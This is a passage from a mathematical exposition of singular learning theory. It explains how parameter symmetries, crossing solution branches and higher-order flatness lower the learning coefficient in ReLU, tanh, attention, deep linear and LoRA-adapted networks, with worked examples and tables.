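The minima are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and λ = 1 at both. Now let w = (w₁ − w₂)/2. Along the line w₁ + w₂ = 3, the product w₁w₂ is 9/4 − w², so the loss is (w² − 1/4)², which is the previous example with θ = 1/2. If we change the target product from 2 to 9/4, the minima merge at (3/2, 3/2). The sum then contributes 1/2 to λ and the difference only 1/4, so λ falls from 1 to 3/4.

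The flattening is a general property of fixed points. Suppose a permutation or sign flip T leaves a solution w* fixed. Small steps v and Tv from w* lead to networks that compute the same function, so they change the outputs equally to first order. The step v − Tv therefore has no first-order effect on the outputs. If the truth is realizable, the Hessian depends only on first-order effects, so it is zero in that direction.

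When T swaps two identical units, the steps v − Tv are those that change the two units by opposite amounts. If each unit has p parameters, counting its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, there are p such directions, and the Hessian has at least p zero eigenvalues. Each zero eigenvalue lowers λ by at least 1/4 on average, so

λ ≤ D/2 − p/4.

In the network with 10 inputs and one output, p = 12, and a pair of identical units lowers λ by at least 3. The same bound applies to a tanh unit whose parameters are all zero, since flipping their signs leaves them unchanged. The reduction can be larger, because some of these directions may be completely flat.

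The argument requires a symmetry of the function, not just of the loss. For example, a network with output wx and target zero has an excess loss proportional to w². This loss is symmetric under a change in the sign of w, and its minimum is at the fixed point w = 0, but the sign change gives a different function, and λ remains 1/2.

A discrete symmetry therefore never lowers λ by itself. It identifies points in parameter space, such as those with identical units or zero units, where λ drops if the network computes the target exactly.

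### How a spare unit connects the copies

A target lies at such a place whenever the network has more units than it needs. Şimşek and colleagues prove that if a network of minimal width has isolated solutions that differ only by permutations, adding one unit to each layer joins them all into a single connected set.

The path between two copies is easy to follow when one unit is enough for the target and the network has two:

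1. The first unit does all the work, and the second has zero outgoing weights. The second unit's incoming weights have no effect, so we can change them until they match those of the first.
2. The two units now respond identically to every input. We can move outgoing weight from the first unit to the second, keeping the total the same.
3. Once all the outgoing weight has moved, the second unit does all the work and the first is spare. The two have traded places, and the function never changed.

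Halfway through the second step, the units' outgoing weights also become equal, so the units are identical and the path crosses a fixed point of the swap.

For a target that needs three units, a network with three units has six isolated solutions, not counting sign flips. With a fourth unit, the solutions form 60 flat subspaces whose union is connected. In 24 of them, one unit has zero outgoing weights, and in the other 36, two units have the same incoming weights. Moving within any of these subspaces leaves the function unchanged.

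## Continuous symmetries: half a unit for each orbit dimension

With a continuous symmetry, the copies of a solution form a curve or surface instead of separate points, so the loss has flat directions even if the network has no spare units. At a typical solution, each dimension of the curve or surface lowers λ by exactly 1/2.

### Why coordinates along the orbit drop out

Let the orbit of a solution w* have dimension g. We can give every parameter near w* one set of coordinates along the orbit and another set across it:

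1. Choose g one-parameter families of symmetries that push w* in independent directions, and let t₁, …, t_g measure how far each one acts.
2. Choose a slice, which is a flat piece of parameter space of dimension D − g that passes through w* and contains none of the orbit's directions. Let s be a position on the slice.
3. Start at s and apply the symmetries by the amounts t. By the inverse function theorem, this reaches every parameter near w* exactly once, so s and t are smooth coordinates with a smooth inverse, and changing to them leaves λ alone.

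The symmetries do not change the loss, so K depends only on s. The near-optimal region consists of the slice's near-optimal region repeated over a fixed range of t, so λ equals the learning coefficient of K on the slice. If K rises quadratically in all D − g directions of the slice, then λ = (D − g)/2. If K is flatter in some of them, λ is lower still.

When the stabilizer of w* is finite, g is the dimension of the symmetry group. Otherwise g is smaller, because a continuous family of symmetries leaves w* fixed. For example, the rotations of ten-dimensional space form a group of dimension 45, but they move a nonzero point only within a sphere of dimension 9, so g is 9.

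### Rescaling a ReLU unit

Liam Carroll, in the series *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, works through the smallest example. The network has one ReLU unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, so its output is a·ReLU(wx). Multiplying w by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves the output unchanged. If the target is θ·ReLU(x) with θ > 0, then for positive weights the excess loss is, up to a constant factor,

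K = (aw − θ)².

The solutions form a valley along the curve aw = θ. For θ = 1, the Fisher information matrix at the solution w = α, a = 1/α has rows (2/α², 2) and (2, 2α²). The second row is α² times the first, so the determinant is zero, and the flat direction runs along the valley. The curvature in the perpendicular direction is 2(α² + 1/α²), which is 4 at α = 1 and about 200 at α = 10.

This difference in steepness does not affect λ. In the coordinates u = aw − θ and t = log w, the loss is u², and the change of coordinates preserves area. Between w = 1/2 and w = 2, the near-optimal region therefore has area 2√ε·log 4, or about 2.77√ε. The area scales as √ε everywhere along the valley, so λ = 1/2 throughout, compared with D/2 = 1.

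Weight decay can remove the valley. Adding μ(w² + a²) to the population loss, with μ fixed between 0 and θ, leaves w = a = √(θ − μ) as the only minimum with positive weights and raises λ to 1. A Gaussian prior contributes a term of the same form, but it does not grow with n, so it changes only the constant in the volume law.

In a larger network, every ReLU unit has its own rescaling. Carroll shows that, for each hidden unit, the derivative of the output is zero in the direction that scales up the incoming weights and bias and scales down the outgoing weights by the same proportion. If H units have nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, rescaling alone gives g = H, so λ is at most (D − H)/2.

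The tanh network with 100 hidden units in the previous section had λ = 600.5. With ReLU units instead, λ is 550.5 at a typical solution, provided each unit switches on and off at a different boundary and every boundary passes through the region where the inputs lie. The ReLU loss is not analytic, but if the inputs have a continuous density, K lies between two constant multiples of the squared distance on the slice, so we can read off the volume directly.

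Carroll also proves, for networks with one hidden layer and two inputs, that rescaling is the only continuous symmetry when the target can't be represented with fewer units and no two units share a boundary. There can also be an unexpected discrete symmetry. For example, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 is the same function as ReLU(−x + 1) + ReLU(x + 1), with both units reversed in direction.

Rescaling works for ReLU because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. Tanh and GELU lack this property. Many language models use SwiGLU blocks, which multiply a gate projection of the input by an "up" projection, then apply a "down" projection to produce the output. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on storing model weights at lower precision, gives a formula in which only the gate passes through a nonlinear function. We can therefore multiply a hidden unit's up weights by any nonzero number and divide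 its down weights by the same number, which gives one orbit dimension per hidden unit.

### Queries and keys

Attention has a much larger symmetry. An attention head lets each position in a sequence collect information from the others. It scores position j for position i by

xᵢᵀABᵀxⱼ / √k,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the embeddings at the two positions, and A and B are the d×k query and key matrices. A softmax then turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. For any invertible k×k matrix ξ, replacing A by Aξ and B by Bξ^(−T), the inverse transpose of ξ times B from the right, gives

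(Aξ)(Bξ^(−T))ᵀ = Aξξ^(−1)Bᵀ = ABᵀ.

The scores stay the same. The matrix ξ has k² entries that we can vary freely near the identity, so the orbit has dimension k² if A and B both have rank k.

Varadarajan and colleagues calculate λ for this case. They freeze every other part of a graph attention model and train only A and B to reproduce the attention weights of a teacher model. If the teacher's product C* = ABᵀ has rank k, with k ≤ d, then

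λ = (2dk − k²)/2 and m = 1.

With d = 64 and k = 8, for example, there are 1,024 parameters, and λ is 480 instead of 512.

The proof first compares K with the squared distance between ABᵀ and C*. It then asks which small steps ΔA and ΔB leave the product unchanged to first order, meaning that

ΔA·Bᵀ + A·ΔBᵀ = 0.

Since B has rank k, solving for ΔA gives ΔA = AX for some k×k matrix X. Substituting this back gives ΔB = −BXᵀ, because A also has rank k. These are exactly the directions along the orbit, and they form a space of dimension k². The derivative of the product therefore has rank 2dk − k² at w* and at all nearby parameters. By the constant rank theorem, the loss behaves like a sum of 2dk − k² squares.

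The comparison between K and the squared distance requires inputs for which every small change in the product changes the attention weights to first order. Varadarajan and colleagues stress that one has to check this for the actual embeddings. The condition can fail because adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax output. If one coordinate of the embedding has the same value at every position, some changes to ABᵀ only shift rows in this way, and λ is lower than the formula gives.

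The same property makes key biases redundant in ordinary attention. A bias added to every key changes all the scores in a row by the same amount, so its k entries are free and lower λ by a further k/2 below half the parameter count.

### Values, outputs and position encodings

After weighting the positions, the head multiplies their embeddings by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. Inserting ξ and its inverse between these two matrices also leaves the function unchanged, which gives another k² dimensions. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that, at almost every parameter, the only other symmetries of a single attention layer are permutations of its heads. The theorem requires all four matrices in each head to have rank k and different heads to have different query–key products.

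If the total width of the heads is fixed at d, each of the h heads has width k = d/h, and their query–key orbits have h·k² = d²/h dimensions in total. Adding heads therefore reduces the share of parameters that is redundant, as *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) also argues.

Grouped-query attention reduces the symmetry because query heads that share a key head must also share one matrix ξ. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) therefore uses one rotation per group when aligning the weights of two models. With 32 query heads and 8 key heads, the query–key orbit has 8k² dimensions instead of 32k².

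Position encodings, which represent each token's position, can have a larger effect. Sinusoidal encodings add a fixed vector to each embedding before attention, so they leave the symmetry intact. Rotary position encodings (RoPE) rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. This puts a rotation matrix R between A and Bᵀ, so ξ must satisfy ξRξ^(−1) = R for every distance between two positions.

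R rotates k/2 pairs of coordinates, each at its own speed. Only matrices that scale and rotate each pair separately commute with all of these rotations. Each pair has two free numbers, so the orbit has dimension k instead of k². Tran and colleagues prove that typical parameters have no further query–key freedom. For a head of width 64, RoPE cuts the query–key orbit from 4,096 dimensions to 64 and raises λ by 2,016.

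| Component | Continuous freedom at a typical parameter | Orbit dimension | Reduction in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh or GELU unit | None | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU unit | Positive rescaling | 1 | 1/2 |
| SwiGLU hidden unit | Rescaling of the up and down weights | 1 | 1/2 |
| Query–key pair, no encoding or sinusoidal | Any invertible k×k matrix | k² | k²/2 |
| Query–key pair, RoPE | Scaling and rotation of k/2 pairs | k | k/2 |
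| Value–output pair | Any invertible k×k matrix | k² | k²/2 |

The table covers symmetries inside single components, but a whole transformer can have others. Tran and colleagues mention one that rotates the entire embedding space, with matching changes to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. This symmetry holds exactly in networks with RMSNorm, which rescales each embedding by its overall size. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out one direction and breaks the symmetry unless the network is first rewritten. Tran and colleagues know of no complete classification of the symmetries of a deep transformer.

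### When the orbit shrinks

Subtracting g/2 works only if the orbit has its usual dimension at the solution. For example, a network might output |w|²x, where |w|² is the sum of the squares of its D weights. Rotating w does not change the function, so the orbits are spheres of dimension D − 1.

If the target is θ²x with θ > 0, the excess loss is proportional to (|w|² − θ²)². The solutions form a sphere of radius θ, and the loss rises quadratically on either side of it, so λ = 1/2 for any number of parameters.

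If the target is zero, the sphere shrinks to a point and the loss becomes |w|⁴. The near-optimal region is a ball of radius ε^(1/4), whose volume is proportional to ε^(D/4), so λ = D/4. This is larger than 1/2 when D > 2. With D = 10, the zero function has λ = 5/2, five times the value for any other function the network can compute. Subtracting half the usual orbit dimension from D/2 would give 1/2, which is too small. Using the orbit dimension at the origin, which is zero, would give 5, which is too large.

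With finite data the change is again gradual. For D = 10 and θ = 0.1, the posterior behaves as if λ were 5/2 until n reaches about 10,000, and as if it were 1/2 after that.

A shrinking orbit doesn't always raise λ. For the single ReLU unit, setting θ = 0 turns the loss into a²w². The rescaling orbit shrinks to a point at the origin, but λ is still 1/2 there, and only the multiplicity rises, from 1 to 2. For the squaring unit in Graziani's example, λ falls from 1/2 to 1/4 when the target becomes zero. At such points, λ depends on how quickly the loss rises in the directions the orbit no longer covers, so we have to calculate it separately.

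The same problem arises in attention if the teacher's product has rank r < k. When the unused columns of A and B are zero, transformations that affect only those columns leave A and B unchanged. Varadarajan and colleagues find that the orbit then has dimension r(2k − r), so subtracting k² is wrong.

### Hidden symmetries

So far we have counted the symmetries that are visible in the architecture. A network may have more. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term "hidden symmetry" for any freedom beyond permuting and rescaling the units, and they describe four ways in which it can arise:

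- A unit stays off for every input, even after small changes to its weights, so those weights have no effect.
- Two units in consecutive layers are never on at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later layer switches off in the region where an earlier layer's parameters would have made a difference.
- All the outputs of a layer lie in a flat subspace, so the boundary of a unit in the next layer can pivot without changing what the unit does on that subspace.

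To see how common this is, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random initializations for each of several small architectures. At each one they estimated the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the function. They did this by computing the rank of the matrix of output derivatives at a large sample of random inputs. At a typical solution, λ is half the functional dimension.

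With depth 4, the functional dimension reached its maximum in 25% of the networks of width 5, 48% of those of width 10 and 66% of those of width 15. With depth 6, the shares were 1%, 3% and 5%. A finite sample of inputs can miss some of the independent changes, so the true shares may be higher. The share no longer rose with width when the number of input units stayed at 5 and only the hidden layers grew.

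These percentages do not show how much λ falls. In layers of width n, a unit that is always off frees about 2n parameters, which lowers λ by about n. A pair of units that are never on together lowers λ by only 1/2. In the wider, shallower networks, the estimated functional dimensions clustered at values n apart, which fits neither case. Grigsby and colleagues suspect that the other two mechanisms cause this clustering.

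They also proved that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, some region of parameter space has no hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, point out a gap in the construction behind this proof. The construction recovers the weights from the places where the boundaries of different units cross, but a later layer can switch off near a crossing and erase it from the final function.

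Grillo and Montúfar close the gap by building networks in which every layer has at least one active unit for all the inputs considered. Their theorem also covers many more architectures. If the input and every hidden layer have width at least 2, there is an open set of parameters that the function determines up to permutation and rescaling. The largest possible functional dimension is therefore D − H, where H is the number of hidden units, and λ = (D − H)/2 at almost every solution in this open set.

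"Most" in the title refers to architectures, not parameters. Grillo and Montúfar also construct open sets of parameters where extra freedom remains even though no smaller network could compute the same function. In these networks, two units in the last hidden layer are always on, so together they act as a linear map. We can insert an invertible 2×2 matrix and its inverse between their incoming and outgoing weights, just as in attention. This gives four dimensions, of which rescaling already accounts for two, so λ falls by one more. The construction requires at least two hidden layers, with at least two units in every layer and at least four in the last hidden layer.

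In tanh networks, by contrast, Grohs and Trödler's theorem rules out any open region with continuous freedom. For ReLU networks, nobody knows how much of parameter space has hidden symmetries. Experiments by Grigsby and colleagues suggest that most of it does when the network is deep and narrow, but the experiments covered only random initializations, and training may change the proportion.

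## Where solution branches meet

A solution set can consist of several smooth pieces, or branches, that cross. λ is no higher at a crossing than on the branches nearby, by the comparison of neighbouring solutions. Whether it is lower depends on how the branches meet, although crossings are commonly said to be what makes λ small in singular models.

### Two lines, three lines and a cusp

The simplest crossing is Levine's example, the loss K = (xy)² with parameters x and y. The learning coefficient λ is 1/2 everywhere on the two axes, but the multiplicity rises from 1 to 2 at the origin, where they cross.

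Dividing the plane around the origin into rings, each with half the radius of the one outside it, shows why. In a ring of radius ρ, the near-optimal points form strips along the axes. Each strip is about √ε/ρ wide and ρ long, so its area is about √ε whatever the radius. The number of rings that matter grows like log(1/ε), so the total area is of order √ε·log(1/ε).

With a third line, as in K = (xy(x + y))², the inner rings contain more near-optimal area than the outer ones. At distance ρ from the origin, the strip along each line has a width of about √ε/ρ², so its area within the ring of radius ρ is about √ε/ρ. This area grows as ρ shrinks, until ρ reaches about ε^(1/6). Nearly every point within that radius is near-optimal, and the area there is of order ε^(1/3). So λ = 1/3 at the origin, although it is 1/2 everywhere else on the three lines.

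The substitution x = u, y = uv confirms this. It turns the loss into u⁶v²(1 + v)² and multiplies the volume element by |u|, so the ratio is 2/6 for u and 1/2 for both v and 1 + v. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) sets out the general case, in which a substitution may need several coordinate patches and λ is the smallest ratio found in any of them.

By the same rule, a normal crossing never lowers λ below its smallest value on the branches that meet there. In suitable coordinates, the loss near the crossing is a product of powers u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)···, and the volume element has no extra factor. The candidates for λ are 1/(2k₁), 1/(2k₂) and so on. Each is the value of λ at a typical point of one branch, so λ at the crossing is the smallest of them, and m is the number of branches that attain it.

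The toy loss w₁²w₂⁴ is also a normal crossing. Its λ is 1/4 at the origin and everywhere else on the axis w₂ = 0, so this value comes from the quartic growth away from that axis, not from the crossing.

In three dimensions, at most three surfaces can cross normally at a point. The three coordinate planes do so at the origin, and (xyz)² has λ = 1/2 and m = 3. Multiplying by (x + y + z)² adds a fourth plane through the origin and lowers λ to 3/8.

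Branches can also lower λ by touching instead of crossing. The parabolas y = x² and y = −x² touch at the origin and give the loss (y² − x⁴)². This loss is at most about ε when |x| is below ε^(1/8) and |y| is below ε^(1/4). That region has area of order ε^(3/8), which is larger than √ε, so λ = 3/8. The cusp y² = x³ is a single curve whose two arms meet in the same direction at a sharp point. For the loss (y² − x³)², the corresponding region has sides ε^(1/6) and ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12.

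| Loss | Solutions near the origin | λ elsewhere on the curve | λ at the origin | m at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | One line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (xy)² | Two lines crossing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| (xy(x + y))² | Three lines crossing | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| (y² − x³)² | A cusp | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1 |
| (y² − x⁴)² | Two parabolas touching | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1 |

For a loss K = f² in two parameters, one can usually read λ off a diagram called the Newton polygon. Each term xⁱyʲ of f gives a point (i, j), and the diagram shows the smallest convex region containing these points and everything above and to the right of them. If the diagonal enters this region at (t, t), then λ is the smaller of 1/(2t) and 1/2. For the cusp, the points are (0, 2) and (3, 0), so the diagonal enters at t = 6/5 and λ = 5/12.

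*Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (2026) proves a version of this recipe for any number of variables, provided the leading terms satisfy a non-degeneracy condition. The recipe can fail without it. For f = (x + y)², the diagram gives 1/2, but the loss is (x + y)⁴ and λ is 1/4. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for two dimensions that doesn't need the condition and finds the exact λ at the origin for any polynomial with rational coefficients.

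At a finite tolerance ε, a normal crossing can appear to lower λ. On the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, the area V where (xy)² ≤ ε is √ε·(4 + 2 log(1/ε)). The slope of log V against log ε is about 0.44 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and approaches 0.5 only slowly as ε shrinks. Someone estimating λ by sampling could easily mistake the logarithmic factor for a lower exponent.

### Branches of different sizes

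In matrix products, the branches at a point often have different dimensions, unlike those in the examples so far. One case is Muta and Imaizumi's linear network, which has a 10×2 matrix U and a 2×3 matrix V. Near a solution where both matrices have rank 1, the loss behaves like a sum of twelve squares plus |a|²|b|², where a holds nine entries from the spare column of U and b holds two from the spare row of V.

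The loss is zero if the twelve squares vanish and either a or b is zero, which gives two branches:

- On the branch a = 0, U has rank 1 and V typically has rank 2. The codimension is 12 + 9 = 21, so the branch has dimension 5, and λ = 10.5.
- On the branch b = 0, U typically has rank 2 and V has rank 1. The codimension is 12 + 2 = 14, so the branch has dimension 12, and λ = 7.

The sizes of the branches explain why Muta and Imaizumi find the larger branch's value, 7, at the point where the two meet. Near the larger branch, the two entries of b must be within order √ε of zero, which gives a volume of order ε. Near the smaller branch, nine entries must be that small, so the volume is of order ε^(9/2). At ε = 10⁻⁴, the volumes are about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹⁸. The smaller branch therefore adds almost nothing to the total, and because the exponents differ, m stays at 1.

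Along the smaller branch, λ therefore drops from 10.5 to 7 at the crossing only because that point also lies on a larger branch. In the three-part identity, the whole drop comes from extra flat dimensions, and the crossing itself contributes nothing.

Muta and Imaizumi's second example has three layers, with 5 inputs, hidden layers of 3 and 2 units, one output, and a target of zero. The product of the three matrices is zero if the output matrix is zero, which imposes two conditions on the weights and gives λ = 1. If the output matrix is not zero, its product with the middle matrix can still be zero, which imposes three conditions and gives λ = 3/2. If that product is not zero either, the input matrix has to satisfy five conditions, and λ = 5/2. (They print 1/2 for the first value, but their formula gives 1.) All three branches meet where every weight is zero, and λ there is again the smallest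 of the three, 1.

### Attention heads with spare width

The same structure appears in an attention head whose target does not need its full width. If the target product C* = ABᵀ has rank k, symmetry explains the whole reduction and λ = (2dk − k²)/2. Varadarajan and colleagues also treat the case where the rank r is below k, at a balanced solution where the unused columns of A and B are zero. They simplify the loss in four steps:

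1. Choose bases in which C* is diagonal, with its r nonzero entries at the upper left. Cut C = ABᵀ into four blocks C₁₁, C₁₂, C₂₁ and C₂₂, where C₁₁ is r×r.
2. Near the solution C₁₁ stays invertible, so we can use it to clear C₁₂ and C₂₁ by Gaussian elimination. The lower-right block then becomes R = C₂₂ − C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹C₁₂, and the rank of C is r plus the rank of R.
3. The blocks C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₁ have r² + 2r(d − r) = r(2d − r) entries, which can all vary independently. Let u hold their deviations from the target.
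4. The remaining block factors as R = VS, where V is a (d − r)×(k − r) matrix and S is a (k − r)×(d − r) matrix. Their entries come from the head's spare width.

The loss therefore behaves like

|u|² + |VS|²,

where |VS|² is the sum of the squared entries of VS. Another r(2k − r) coordinates run along the orbit and do not affect the loss.

The solutions near this point have u = 0 and VS = 0. Let s = k − r be the spare width. If V has rank j, every column of S must lie in the kernel of V, which has dimension s − j. Each j from 0 to s gives one branch, and its codimension among the entries of V and S is (d − r)s − j(s − j). The branch with V = 0 and the branch with S = 0 are the smallest. The largest branch splits the spare width as evenly as possible between V and S and has codimension (d − r)s − ⌊s²/4⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

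Half the codimension is an upper bound on λ. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe calculated the exact value for products of two matrices in 2005, and in this case it equals the bound. Varadarajan and colleagues use their result to obtain

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [(d − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋]/2.

The multiplicity m is 1 if k − r is even. If k − r is odd, two values of j tie for the largest branch, so m = 2. As in the full-rank case, the formula requires that every small change in ABᵀ changes the output for some of the inputs.

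For d = 4 and k = 2, the head has 16 parameters and D/2 = 8:

| Rank r of the target | λ | m | Half the Hessian rank | Symmetry | Extra flat dimensions | Higher-order flatness or irregular crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

Subtracting k² from the parameter count and halving the result would give 6 in every row. Counting only the directions with positive curvature would give 3.5 in the second row and 0 in the third, which is too low. The entries of V and S have no effect on the Hessian, but most of them are not free.

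When r = 1, V is a column of three entries and S is a row of three entries, so |VS|² = |V|²|S|². The two solution branches, V = 0 and S = 0, are equally large, and their crossing contributes 3/2 to λ. With a million examples, reducing the target's rank from 2 to 1 lowers the free energy by 13.8 nats through λ and another 2.6 through m.

When r = 0, three branches meet at the point where both matrices are zero. A = 0 and B = 0 have codimension 8 each, and the third branch, where both matrices have rank 1, has codimension 7. The loss is quartic in all 16 directions at this point, so the ball in which every parameter is near-optimal has radius of order ε^(1/4) and volume of order ε^(16/4) = ε⁴. This is much smaller than the volume along the largest branch, which is of order ε^3.5, so the ball does not lower the exponent. With three lines in a plane, the ball had the larger volume.

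The symmetry part in the last row is 1.5 instead of 2 because a typical point of the largest branch has a stabilizer of dimension 1. For general d and k, symmetry lowers λ by [k² − ⌊s²/4⌋]/2, extra flat dimensions lower it by [(d − k)s + 2⌊s²/4⌋]/2, and the crossing contributes nothing. With d = 64 and k = 8, λ is 480 for a target of rank 8, 366 for rank 4 and 248 for rank 0. Between rank 8 and rank 0, the reduction from symmetry falls from 32 to 24, while the reduction from extra flat dimensions rises from 0 to 240.

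As with merging minima, the change is gradual when data are finite. If the target has rank 2 but its second singular value is only 0.01, the posterior behaves as if the rank were 1 until n reaches about 10,000.

Varadarajan and colleagues do not calculate λ at solutions where some of the unused columns are nonzero. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove a result that rules out lower values there. Symmetry transformations can move any pair of factors towards a limiting pair in which both factors have the same rank as their product. For example, if only A has nonzero unused columns, we can shrink them towards zero while stretching the matching columns of B, which stay zero. λ is constant along the way and cannot rise in the limit. All the limiting pairs with a given product lie on one orbit, which includes the balanced pair, so λ takes its lowest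 value on that orbit.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies more than two matrices, and its solution set typically has many branches of different dimensions. Its global λ still equals c/2, where c is the codimension of the solution set, for every target the network can produce. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show this by comparing Aoyagi's formula for λ with their own formula for c. They therefore call these networks "mildly singular".

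When the target is zero, λ equals c/2 even at the point where all weights are zero, where every branch meets and one would most expect the equality to fail. Multiplying all the weights by a common nonzero factor turns a solution into another solution with the same λ. Shrinking that factor to zero carries every solution to the point where all weights are zero, so λ is lowest there. For individual solutions in general, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expect λ to equal half the local codimension but have not proved it.

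Their formula and Aoyagi's give these values for a network in which every layer has width 4 and the target is zero:

| Number of weight matrices | D/2 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 24 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 32 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 80 | 5 | 25 |

With four or more matrices, λ stays at 5. For layers of width d, it settles at d(d + 1)/4. Further layers create more branches of the same largest size, which raise only the multiplicity, as in a normal crossing. When d = 1, the network is a chain of N single weights. Its loss, (w₁w₂···w_N)², is a normal crossing with λ = 1/2 and multiplicity m = N. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's version of the multiplicity formula gives N − 1 here because it omits the final "+1" in Aoyagi's.

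With multiplicities this large, the leading terms of the free energy formula alone are a poor guide at a sample size of one million. For ten matrices, the term (m − 1) log log n is about 63 nats, almost as much as the 69 nats of λ log n. However, the constant factor in Aoyagi's expansion contains 1/(m − 1)!, which cancels about 55 of the 63 nats.

If the target has full rank, λ is 8 at every depth, because each added matrix brings 16 parameters and 16 orbit dimensions. With ten matrices, symmetry therefore lowers λ by 72 from half the parameter count, and a zero target lowers it by only 3 more. When the layer width d is large, depth combined with a zero target can at most halve λ, from d²/2 with one matrix to about d²/4 with many.

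The order of the layers makes no difference to c when the target is zero, which surprised Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi. A three-layer network with widths 5, 3, 2 and 1 has 23 weights. Rearranging the widths as 5, 1, 3 and 2 reduces this to 14, but λ is 1 in both cases.

Aoyagi also adds a bias vector to every layer, which raises λ by half the number of outputs, whatever the depth. All biases before the last layer's are completely redundant, because the later layers turn them into a constant added to the output, and the last bias can already produce any such constant.

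### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune large networks. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. Because the update is a product of two matrices, Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula may give λ, but Ferry and colleagues show that whether it does depends on the frozen network around the adapted layer.

They replace the network's output by its linear approximation in BA. Changing the entry in row i and column j of the update then changes the output in proportion to the product of the output's sensitivity to unit i of the layer and the activity of input j. If this product is zero for every input, changing that entry has no effect on the output. More generally, some combinations of changes to several entries may have no effect. If no nonzero matrix of such changes has rank at most the rank of the adapter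 plus the rank of the true update, the loss is comparable to the squared distance between BA and the true update, and the formula applies.

A 2×2 example shows what happens otherwise. The adapter has rank 1, with A = (a₁, a₂) and B = (b₁, b₂), and the true update is 1 at the upper left and 0 elsewhere. Let u = a₁b₁ − 1.

| Visible entries of the update | Near the solution, the loss behaves like | λ | m |
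|---|---|---|---|
| All four | u² + a₂² + b₂² | 3/2 | 1 |
| All except the upper right | u² + b₂² | 1 | 1 |
| Only the two on the diagonal | u² + a₂²b₂² | 1 | 2 |

Hiding the upper-right entry makes a₂ a free parameter, and λ falls by 1/2. Hiding the lower-left entry as well creates a second branch, on which b₂ is free and a₂ is zero. The two branches meet at a normal crossing, so m rises and λ stays the same.

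Let κ be the number of independent directions in which the update can change to first order without visible effect. Ferry and colleagues prove that, at a solution where A, B and BA have equal rank, λ is lower than the formula's value by at least κ/4. In the second row of the table, κ = 1 and the reduction is 1/2, which is more than the bound of 1/4. In the third row, κ = 2 and the reduction is 1/2, equal to the bound.

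They also give an example in which the true update is not the most degenerate solution. The matrices are 3×3, the adapter has rank 2, the true update has rank 1, and the invisible changes form a three-dimensional space. Adding an invisible change to the true update gives another solution if the result has rank at most 2. The changes that meet this condition form three planes. Two of them cross at the true update, where λ = 3 and m = 2. All three cross at a different update, of rank 2, where λ = 3 and m = 3. The global pair is therefore (3, 3), and a calculation at the true update alone would give the right λ but the wrong m. The theory also allows λ to be lower away from the true update, but that does not happen in this example.

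Ferry and colleagues compared the theory with estimates of λ from sampling. In one experiment, they generated data from the linear approximation of a frozen ReLU network with four hidden layers. When the adapter and the true update both had rank 2, the estimates agreed with a count of the quadratic directions. They were lower than Aoyagi and Watanabe's value, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. When the adapter had rank 8 and the true update had rank 1, the estimates were far above the count of quadratic directions but still below Aoyagi and Watanabe's value. This fits the normal form, in which spare width contributes a term like |VS|² that does not affect the Hessian but adds to λ.

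The largest experiment fine-tuned single attention projections in RoBERTa, a language model with 12 layers of width 768, on 512 sentence pairs. A rank-8 adapter has 12,288 parameters, and the formula gives λ = 6,112 for a true update of rank 8. Every estimate was below 256. The small data set probably explains much of this gap. With one output per pair, 512 pairs can constrain at most 512 directions to first order, which would add 256 to λ. The estimates were also below half the rank of the Fisher information matrix. At an exact solution, λ cannot be that low, so the sampler probably missed directions in which the loss rises very slowly.

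In a smaller task, where Ferry and colleagues adapted digit classifiers to rotated images, the error of the linear approximation was small early in fine-tuning but eventually became as large as the change in the output. The calculated values of λ therefore describe adapters that stay close to the pretrained network.

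## Higher-order flatness when the target is simpler than the network

Deep linear networks have a global λ of exactly c/2, so higher-order flatness contributes nothing to their reduction. Nonlinear activations change this. A network with one input and two tanh units is enough to show how:

f(x) = a₁·tanh(b₁x) + a₂·tanh(b₂x).

The network has four parameters, so D/2 = 2. Its only symmetries are permutations and sign flips, so g = 0, and any reduction in the learning coefficient below D/2 must come from extra flat dimensions or slow growth of the loss. Throughout, the inputs vary over a continuous range around zero.

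### Two units, three targets

When the target needs both units, with nonzero weights and b₁ ≠ ±b₂, the solutions are eight isolated points. The loss rises quadratically from each one in all four directions, so λ = 2.

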